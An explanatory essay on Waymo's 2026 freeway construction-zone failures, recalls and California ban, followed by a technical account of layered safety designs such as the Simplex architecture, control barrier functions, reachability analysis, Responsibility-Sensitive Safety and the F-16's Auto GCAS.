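Driving on freeways without human supervision is very difficult for a machine, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee, even though a car there is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated intersections. He writes that the Google project that became Waymo could already drive on freeways under human supervision by 2013. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reported that in November 2025 Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer paying passengers freeway rides without a human supervisor.

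On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. The works were planned in advance, so the company could find out about them beforehand. The events appear in Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

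On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. One passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police, according to SFist (2026). He also posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day.

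According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo changed the software to recognise such zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. The filing says the return to freeways began on 25 June, although *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts the gradual return of passenger rides in late July.

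Despite the changes, there were eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

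Waymo updated its software that same day, 6 November, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A spokesman said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

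On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no permanent remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had already completed the update for that problem on 6 November. The company said that nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing in the closed-lane incidents, and by its own figures its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

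### What sophistication contributed

In May, Waymo said that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they would pass about 400,000 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents, or about one for every 36,000 zones. The failure rate on freeways must be higher, because the 10,000 daily passes include city streets, where Waymo does most of its driving. Still, roadworks differ in layout, signs and machinery, and no engineer could have written a separate rule for each one, so the figures are good evidence that a sophisticated controller copes with a great deal of variety.

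A long run of successes can conceal a serious fault. A test programme could record thousands of correct passes without including the arrangement of cones that leads a car into a work crew.

One of the two causes in the July filing, giving priority to the wrong hazard, is a fault that only a fairly sophisticated controller can have. A car that weighs hazards against one another can drive through a line of cones to get away from something else. A simpler car with a fixed rule against crossing a line of cones would not make this mistake, though it might stop abruptly in fast traffic. The other cause, failing to recognise the zone, would make the fixed rule fail too, because the car can apply the rule only after it has recognised the cones.

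Marron and colleagues had described a closely related situation six years earlier, in which a car's lane is empty while the other lane is full of queuing vehicles. They recommend that the car join the queue, because the empty lane is probably blocked. They also suggest giving machines broad rules, such as slowing down whenever they cannot interpret what is happening. Waymo's June software contained a narrow version of that rule, which reduced speed when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but such rules only work if the car detects that something is unusual.

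### Patching one case at a time

Waymo's other recalls followed a similar course. Its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on while the lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo sent out a fix in late 2025. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, and that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it was in place.

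Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June, lists three problems (floods, school buses and construction zones) for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept driving and then had further incidents. Koopman asked whether the cause was the company's switch to end-to-end learning, in which a trained network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. Engineers cannot simply find and rewrite a faulty rule in such a network. They have to retrain it or add something around it, then check that nothing else has changed. The July filing does not give enough engineering detail to answer Koopman's question.

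The heavy tail partly explains this record, since a growing fleet keeps meeting new kinds of trouble, but it does not explain why a fleet would meet the same trouble again after a fix. In the freeway case, this probably happened because "construction zone" covers many different situations. Waymo's April measures dealt with closures that appear in road authorities' plans, but they could not help with cones that a car had to detect and interpret for itself. If each version of a hazard needs its own fix, there are more rare situations to handle than there appear to be.

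The school bus and hand signal failures suggest the same thing. In both cases the cars stopped correctly and then moved off too soon, and Waymo needed a separate recall for each. A person who had learned to wait until a bus's lights went off would probably also wait for an officer who had stepped behind a van.

This also makes it hard for Waymo to show that the problem is over. According to Potter's summary, California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards". Waymo can show that it has corrected each recorded incident, but it said much the same in June, when only 13 had been recorded.

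### Withdrawing to a smaller domain

Withdrawing from freeways immediately kept Waymo's driverless robotaxis out of closed freeway lanes, because freeways are easy to recognise and do not move. Waymo's narrower restrictions had been less successful. In April it had tried to keep its cars out of construction zones while still letting them use freeways, which required knowing where those zones were at every moment. Koopman concludes that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice", since they depend on tracking every hazard in real time. The restrictions that work are therefore likely to be crude ones that also forbid a great deal of safe driving.

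Waymo still serves all 15 of its metropolitan areas on ordinary streets, with more than half a million rides a week. Passengers who would have taken a freeway are now likely to have a slower trip. Their route also passes pedestrians, cyclists and intersections, which freeways lack, so a smaller operating domain does not necessarily make every trip safer.

The cars will meet surprises on those streets too. The officer whose signals a Waymo lost sight of was directing traffic at an intersection, well inside the domain to which the company has now withdrawn. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out. A developer could exclude officers and power cuts only by taking the cars off public roads.

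## A simple safety layer over a complex controller

Designers of a machine that has to handle surprises can let a complex controller drive it and add a simpler part that overrides dangerous commands. The best-known form of this layered design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a thesis in Sha's group, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

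### The Simplex architecture step by step

A Simplex system consists of a complex controller, a fallback controller and a monitor. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an algorithm for it that amounts to four steps in each control cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by carrying out that command for one cycle.
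3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable region, the actuators carry out the command.
4. Otherwise they carry out the fallback controller's command.

Yang, Islam and colleagues define the recoverable region as the states from which the fallback controller guarantees recovery and keeps the machine safe from then on. The region excludes states in which nothing bad has happened yet but a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

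For the braking train, the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The recoverable region is the set of states from which this braking would stop the train before its limit, which is the invariant from the safety proof. Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second with 131 metres left, and its engine, brakes and one-second cycle are the same as before, but its complex controller is faulty and proposes full acceleration every time.

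| Time (s) | Metres left | Speed (m/s) | Metres left after accelerating | Metres then needed to stop | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 20 | 110.5 | 110.25 | Accelerate |
| 1 | 110.5 | 21 | 89 | 121 | Brake |
| 2 | 90.5 | 19 | 71 | 100 | Brake |
| 3 | 72.5 | 17 | 55 | 81 | Brake |

The monitor allows the first command because the train could still stop afterwards. It rejects every later command, and the train stops 25 centimetres short of the limit.

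The second row shows why the monitor has to predict the next state. The train needs 110.25 metres to stop and has 110.5, so it is still in the recoverable region. A monitor that checked only the present state would let the train accelerate for another second. The train would then overshoot the limit by 32 metres, even if it started braking in the next cycle.

The train's monitor can use a formula for the recoverable region, but for many machines nobody has found one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, in which the monitor simulates what the fallback controller would do from the predicted state. The monitor allows the command if the simulated machine stays safe until it reaches a condition it can maintain indefinitely. For a car, that condition might be standing still in a safe place, and for an aeroplane, flying in a circle. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings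 than a formula worked out in advance, but it needs more computing power during operation, and it gets less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

With this method, engineers do not have to prove beforehand that the fallback controller always finds a safe manoeuvre, because if the controller fails to find a new one, the machine can carry out the last manoeuvre that passed the check.

### Why the proof can ignore the complex controller

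A machine that starts in the recoverable region is guaranteed to stay there, whatever the complex controller proposes. The proof has two cases. If the monitor allows a command, it has already checked that the next state is in the region. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback controller acts, and the region is defined so that the fallback controller always keeps the machine inside it. Either way, the machine begins the next cycle in the region, and the same reasoning applies again.

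Neither case depends on how the complex controller works. The controller could be a neural network with a trillion weights or a program that picks commands at random. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller.

With this design, a machine can be both provably safe and adaptable. Only the monitor and the fallback controller have to be simple, because nobody has to predict what the complex controller will do.

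In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper, the unpredictable component can also be a person. After surgery, some patients control an infusion pump that gives them a painkiller when they press a button. The drug can be lethal, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button, even though nobody can verify the patient's behavior.

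Sha's group also let strangers try to defeat the design. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's article, describes Telelab, a laboratory with a real inverted pendulum (a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base). People could upload their own control software over the internet, including software with deliberate bugs. When the uploaded software's control got worse, Telelab took over and kept the pendulum up.

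### What the guarantee assumes

The proof makes no demands on the complex controller, but it makes several on the rest of the system. The train that starts with 131 metres left shows how much each of them matters:

- The monitor's software must carry out the check correctly. A programmer who leaves out the prediction causes the 32-metre overshoot described above.
- The estimate of the machine's state must be accurate. If the speedometer shows 20 metres per second when the train is doing 21, the train overshoots by 11.5 metres.
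- The model must be accurate. If the brakes slow the train by 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2, it overshoots by 12 metres.
- The fallback controller must work whenever the monitor calls on it, and so must the brakes.
- The switch must be fast enough. If the train keeps accelerating for half a second after the monitor has rejected the command, it overshoots by nearly 16 metres.

Designers deal with small errors by adding safety margins, which make the monitor stricter. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt the monitor or the fallback controller. If all three run on one computer, for example, the complex software might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up the processor time the monitor needs.

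The guarantee also covers only the requirement that the engineers wrote down. The monitor keeps the train from passing the limit but does nothing to stop the complex controller from opening the doors between stations. Hobbs and colleagues do not consider a monitor a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller. Their caution makes sense, because a bad controller would make the train depend on the monitor's assumptions many times a day instead of once a year.

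### When checking is easier than doing

Sha explains the idea behind Simplex using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a program that uses bubble sort, a simple but slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. They also have a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. Sha shows how they can use the fast program safely.

The fast program may rearrange the items in the list, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. Without this restriction, the fast program could turn the list 5, 3, 7 into 1, 2, 3, which is in order but has the wrong items. The component then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out before the fast program finishes, the bubble sort sorts the list instead.

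The final answer is therefore always correct, and getting it never takes much longer than the bubble sort would. For a list of a million items, a bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons and a good fast method about 20 million. The check needs just under one million, because it only compares each item with the next.

Foo's slides give an even simpler version from the 2001 article. The fast program passes its output to the bubble sort, which serves as both the checker and the fallback. If the list is already in order, the bubble sort can confirm this in a single pass. If not, it finishes the sorting.

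Platzer's prover KeYmaera X benefits from the same difference. Finding a proof can take a lot of ingenuity, but the prover's trusted core, cut from 66,000 lines to 2,000, only has to confirm that each step follows a known rule. Platzer told Creighton that automation can be "much more courageous" with such a safety net.

A program can check whether a list is in order, but often there is no way to check whether a steering or braking command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine could still recover afterwards. If a command might make recovery impossible, the monitor rejects it. Otherwise the command gets "the benefit of doubt". Driving a train well means keeping to a timetable, saving energy and giving passengers a smooth ride, but the monitor only compares the train's stopping point with a limit.

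That comparison is easy partly because the train gets its limit from the scheduler. A self-driving car has to work out its own limits from sensor data. For example, whether it can safely merge into a gap on a freeway depends on whether the driver behind will make room, whether a van is hiding a motorcycle and whether the lane is open to traffic. Both the planner that chooses the manoeuvre and the monitor that checks it need this information. A monitor that could interpret the scene well enough would be about as complex as the planner, and as hard to verify.

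Designers can have the monitor check something easier, such as whether any solid object lies within the car's stopping distance. Such a monitor would stop a car from hitting a parked truck, but it would have let Waymo's cars drive between two widely spaced cones into a closed lane, as long as the lane ahead was empty. The layered design therefore works best when the danger can be described by a few quantities that the machine can measure reliably.

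### Switching, filtering and shielding

Simplex is one of several ways to put a monitor over a complex controller. The names overlap in practice, but the designs act differently. Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second with only 130 metres left, slightly too little for a full second of acceleration, and the complex controller proposes to accelerate:

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
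| Switching (Simplex) | The fallback controller takes over and brakes at 2 m/s² |
| Filtering | The monitor reduces the acceleration from 1 to 0.93 m/s² |
| Shielding | The monitor removes "accelerate" from the list of available actions, which leaves "brake" |
| Doer/checker | The checker rejects the command, and the designers must decide separately what happens next |

Switching is the easiest to understand, but near the edge of the recoverable region, the machine may alternate rapidly between its two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to keep the fallback controller in charge until the machine is well inside the region.

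A filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed. If p is the acceleration that the complex controller proposes, the filter chooses the value u that makes (u − p)² as small as possible while satisfying

20 + u/2 + (20 + u)²/4 ≤ 130.

This is the earlier braking rule with u in place of full acceleration. The largest u that satisfies the condition is about 0.93. In this example the filter gains the train only one second, because the train then has to brake at full force anyway. Starting the filter earlier makes the response smoother, but the filter then alters commands in more situations. Filtering also takes more computation than switching, and it needs controls that the machine can adjust gradually.

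A shield intervenes on individual actions without taking control away from the complex controller. Researchers often use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the shield can work during training, when the program would otherwise learn from real collisions.

The doer/checker pattern is more general than Simplex. One component does the work, and an independent, more trustworthy component accepts or rejects the result. The prover KeYmaera X fits this pattern. Simplex adds a fallback controller because a moving vehicle, unlike a prover, must still act after a rejection.

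### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Versions of the layered design have been in service for decades. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which Sha counts as simple because engineers had used them for over 25 years and understood them well. The 777 should always fly in a way that these older laws could still stabilise.

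The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has a more visible record. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The complex controller here is the pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path touches the ground profile, which includes a safety margin, the autopilot takes over. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, it abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues classify the system as a Simplex design that uses simulation.

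In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, when the aircraft is too slow to complete the recovery, or when a part that the system relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

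These exceptions mean that Auto GCAS does not offer the full Simplex guarantee, which has to hold whatever the complex controller does. A pilot who turns the system off can still fly into a mountain. But the designers had good reason to accept a weaker guarantee. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery could safely start. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each pull-up, the researchers measured how much time remained before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that remaining, the recovery does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled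 up. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller safety margins and less protection.

In flight tests before the system entered service, the team carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, put the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by July 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin’s Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (2026).

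Before the system entered service, its developers expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk. The number of pilots saved passed 10 within about six years. However, a count of saves leaves out aircraft that crashed despite the system or with it switched off, so it can't be used to calculate how far the crash rate has fallen. It also leaves out unnecessary recoveries. The 1.5-second rule is a design criterion and does not show how often these have happened in service.

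Air forces evidently find Auto GCAS's record convincing. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026 Israel's defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a crash-avoidance system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. That system will also take over if the pilot loses consciousness.

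The layered design succeeded here because it suits the problem unusually well. Flying a combat mission is complicated, but mountains do not move and engineers can map them in advance, so the monitor does not have to recognise anything or predict what other people will do.

### Simplex with neural networks

In the F-16, the complex controller is a person. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on two physical machines with neural networks as the complex controllers. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into virtual machines, to run the neural network under Linux in one and the monitor and fallback controller in another. A crash or cyber-attack on the network's side should therefore leave the safety layer intact, as Sha's protection requirement specifies.

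The first machine was an inverted pendulum on a motor-driven arm. A small network with 769 parameters, trained in a simulator, kept it upright. The fallback controller was a standard formula that multiplies the errors in the angles and speeds by fixed numbers. The researchers used a model of the pendulum under this controller to calculate an oval-shaped region of states from which the pendulum could recover.

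The monitor combined the pendulum's two angles and two speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the calculated region. If the number reached 1, the fallback controller took over and kept control until the number fell below 0.1, which prevented the system from switching rapidly back and forth. The monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's output was late.

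When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control. Calculating the danger number took less than half a microsecond. Getting a command from the network, including communication between the virtual machines, took up to 3,976 microseconds, barely within the 4,000-microsecond control cycle.

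However, this monitor checked only the pendulum's present state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and the calculated region was much smaller than the real one. The problem never occurred in their experiments, which are therefore good evidence that switching works in practice, but the system does not have the Simplex guarantee.

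The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along about 20 metres of corridor with two turns. A neural network set its speed and direction using distances measured by lidar, a laser sensor. The monitor used only the distances ahead and to either side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety layer limited its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

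The researchers chose these distances by experiment because wheel slip made braking hard to model. In one test, the rover approached a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second and stopped in time. In another, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

A third test simulated an attack by doubling the speeds the network commanded. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The safety layer limited the rover's speed whenever it came too near the walls, and the rover reached the end without an emergency stop.

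The rover's protection at the sides was weaker. Larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about two metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues made them smaller. They considered this sufficient because the network cannot, by design, command more than 1 metre per second. But a Simplex proof should not rely on the complex controller, as this reasoning does, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover got through, but one successful run is weak evidence that it always would.

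The safety layer also added complexity that Nesti and colleagues describe as "non-negligible". On the rover, the monitor's side needed two processor cores and ran its own copy of Linux and ROS 2, a large collection of robot software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The check itself compares a few distances with fixed thresholds, but it depends on all the software underneath it working.

### Nvidia's two driving systems

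Nvidia is bringing a layered design to ordinary roads, where checking is much harder. Its DRIVE AV software contains two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. One is an end-to-end AI stack that uses the company's Alpamayo model, and the other is a classical stack with separate perception and planning parts. Nvidia describes the classical stack as "safety-certified" and the AI stack as suited to complex situations. The software debuts in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "Level 2++" system, which means the car can steer, accelerate and brake on city streets but a human driver must supervise it.

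Engineers traditionally verify a large system by checking its parts separately and then showing that they work together. In Nvidia's announcement of its Halos safety programme, Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on self-driving cars, says that end-to-end systems "preclude" this approach. An end-to-end network has no separate perception and planning parts to check, so it is more natural to base a safety argument on the classical stack, which does have them.

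But the classical stack is too complex to count as a simple monitor. It has to interpret the scene to judge a manoeuvre, so Nvidia has in effect built a second driving system. The classical stack can catch the AI's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones, and nobody has proved that it interprets every scene correctly.

Nvidia has had outside organisations examine parts of its work. The Nvidia announcement lists a safety assessment of DRIVE AV by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. It also says the car's operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, the automotive standard for faults in electronics and software. These assessments are evidence of careful engineering, but they do not measure how well the car recognises a closed lane, which it can misjudge even when all its electronics and software are working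 as designed.

The claim that the two stacks together make driving safer is based on Nvidia's own description. The company gives no figures for how often the classical stack overrides the AI, how many of those interventions are necessary or how many dangerous manoeuvres both stacks miss. Researchers could measure these by running the same simulated journeys with and without the classical stack and comparing collisions and unnecessary braking. Crash statistics from the CLA would be harder to interpret, because its human drivers will also correct some mistakes.

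## How strict the monitor must be

A train moving at 20 metres per second can stop within 100 metres, but its monitor forbids acceleration unless 130.75 metres are left. The extra distance allows for a one-second control cycle, during which the train could speed up before the monitor can act again. The required distance grows with everything else that the designers cannot rule out:

| Longest control cycle | Weakest braking assumed | Distance needed to allow acceleration |
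|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 130.75 m |
| 2 s | 2 m/s² | 163 m |
| 1 s | 1 m/s² | 241 m |
| 2 s | 1 m/s² | 284 m |

Suppose the brakes achieve 2 metres per second squared on dry rails and 1 on wet rails. A monitor that cannot distinguish wet rails from dry ones has to use the lower figure every day. With a one-second cycle, it forbids the train to accelerate with 200 metres left, even though accelerating would be safe on a dry day. Conservatism means forbidding safe behaviour in this way because the monitor must allow for the worst case. The designers could add a detector for wet rails, but then the safety proof would have to cover the detector as well. Designing the monitor therefore involves the same conflict between predictability and flexibility, because a simple monitor has to treat many different situations as the worst case.

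A monitor can be stricter than necessary even without pessimistic assumptions. For most machines, engineers can calculate only part of the recoverable region, and the monitor has to forbid the rest. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the calculated region may be far smaller than the largest possible one. They suggest comparing monitors by the size of their calculated regions, and by how often and how strongly each one intervenes when paired with the same faulty controller.

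### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how much room for error a machine has left. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge (the opposite sign from the barrier functions that Adhikary and Dey use). For the train, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after braking to a stop:

h = e − x − v²/(2B).

The machine stays safe if h never falls below zero. A monitor could wait until h reaches zero and then stop it from falling, but the correction would be abrupt. The usual condition instead limits how fast h may fall at every moment:

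dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The designer chooses α, which must be zero when h is zero and increase with h. The machine can use up its room quickly while it has plenty, slowly when little is left, and not at all at the edge.

The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive number. The train's h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), where a is its acceleration, so the condition becomes

a ≤ B(kh/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second with B = 2, the choice of k has these effects:

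| k (per second) | Full acceleration allowed down to | Braking required below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 m | 140 m |
| 1 | 130 m | 120 m |
| 2 | 115 m | 110 m |

A small k makes the train slow down early and gently, while a large k lets it continue for longer before braking harder. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off for α in general. A smoother ride therefore means giving up some freedom, even when the model is perfect.

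The condition must hold at every instant, but a computer that acts once a second cannot ensure this. With k = 1, the train may accelerate at full power with 130 metres left. If it does so for a whole second, it will pass its limit by 75 centimetres, as the earlier braking rule showed. Designers have to shorten the cycle or add a margin.

They also need to find a suitable h, which must include the speed so that the commanded acceleration affects how fast h changes. The remaining distance e − x is unsuitable on its own because it changes at the rate −v whatever acceleration the monitor chooses.

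In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list further problems with filters based on barrier functions. If the command enters the machine's equations in a complicated way, the search for the nearest safe command may not finish in time. If several constraints conflict, there may be no safe command. They also report that filters can chatter near the edge of the safe region, whereas Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a way to avoid chatter. Both can be right, because a filter's output changes smoothly with the machine's state, but a noisy sensor can make the measured state jump.

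### Reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the whole recoverable region. It treats control as a game in which the controller maximises the machine's smallest future safety margin and a disturbance, such as wind or weak brakes, minimises it. Let l(z) be the safety margin in state z, which for the train is the distance left before the limit. The method calculates V(z), the smallest value of l that will occur from z onwards if both players act optimally. The state is recoverable if V(z) is at least zero. For a train with reliable brakes, 130 metres left and a speed of 20 metres per second, V is 30 metres, because the controller's best option is to brake at once, which stops the train 30 metres before the limit.

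A computer finds V by dividing the possible states into a grid. It starts with V equal to l everywhere and then repeatedly applies the rule

new V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of min over d of V(z′) },

where u is the command, d is the disturbance, and z′ is the state that they lead to after one short time step. The calculation stops when the values no longer change. As the steps become shorter, the rule turns into a differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

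Apart from rounding to the grid, this calculation forbids nothing that is recoverable under the model. Jäger and colleagues say such methods capture the exact shape of the region. But the grid must hold a value for every combination of the variables. With 100 points per variable, a train's position and speed require 10,000 values. A car described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed requires 100 million. Two such cars require 10¹⁶, which would fill 40 petabytes at four bytes per value. Designers can shrink the grid by leaving out variables, but they then have to assume the worst about those variables.

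Another approach is to calculate, while the machine is running, a set that contains every state it could reach from its present state in the next few seconds. The monitor intervenes if any state in the set is dangerous. This avoids calculating the whole region, but it can also make the monitor stricter than necessary, because of a problem called the wrapping effect. Computers usually store the set as a simple shape, such as an upright box. If the motion turns the box by 45 degrees, the computer has to draw a new upright box around it, with twice the area. After ten such turns the box is about a thousand times too large, and may include a collision that could never happen. More flexible shapes fit better but take longer to compute.

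### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

On a road, the worst case depends on what other people might do. If a monitor assumed that any nearby car could swerve or stop dead at any moment, it would hardly let a self-driving car into traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a less pessimistic set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their rule for following another car requires a distance of at least

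d = v₁T + AT²/2 + (v₁ + AT)²/(2B) − v₂²/(2C).

The first three terms are the train's braking rule, with v₁ as the speed of the car behind and T as its reaction time. The last term is new and subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front, which is moving at v₂, assuming that it brakes no harder than C.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car reacts within a second, might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared before reacting, and then brakes at 4 or more. If the car in front could stop instantly, the rule would require a gap of 75.6 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, 50.6 metres are enough. If the designers assume that it brakes at no more than 4, the distance falls to 25.6 metres. For comparison, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the next car leaves 40 metres.

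*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the formula with a proof in KeYmaera X that cars following the rules for driving in one direction do not collide. But the proof assumes limits on acceleration and braking that a driver or an accident can exceed. If the car in front hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, a car obeying the rule 50.6 metres behind it could hit the wreck at about 50 kilometres per hour.

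The rules are meant to ensure that a self-driving car does not cause a crash, though it could still be in one. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car in traffic followed the rules. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) says more cautiously that accidents would be rare. Both claims depend on human drivers following the rules too, which they have not agreed to do.

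The second of these papers also points out that the rules can assign responsibility badly when a car breaks them in a way that helps other road users. For example, a driver who brakes less than the rules require may be leaving room for a truck close behind.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* tests the rules against 37 types of pre-crash situation that account for about 99.4 per cent of light-vehicle crashes in the United States. This is a useful check that the rules address the common kinds of crash, but it is the developer's own analysis, and a list of crash types does not show how often drivers exceed the assumed limits. Counting how often cars in recorded traffic brake harder than C or react more slowly than T would be a more direct test. Designers could then see how much distance a safer assumption would add. In the example above, raising C from 8 to 10 adds 5 metres.

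A fixed distance also separates safe from unsafe more sharply than human drivers do. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a reference driver to decide whether a self-driving car could have avoided a simulated collision. The main reference is a model that brakes harder as the danger grows, because this is closer to how humans brake than a switch between safe and unsafe. The paper uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an additional check.

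### Bounds that tighten with experience

A monitor can also start with pessimistic assumptions and relax them as the machine measures its surroundings. Feng and colleagues developed a way to do this without giving up the safety proof. For something uncertain, such as the strength of the brakes, their proof uses a bound that can change during operation instead of a fixed figure. The proof holds as long as the bound is true, so the monitor can use a better value as soon as it has one, and nobody has to redo the proof.

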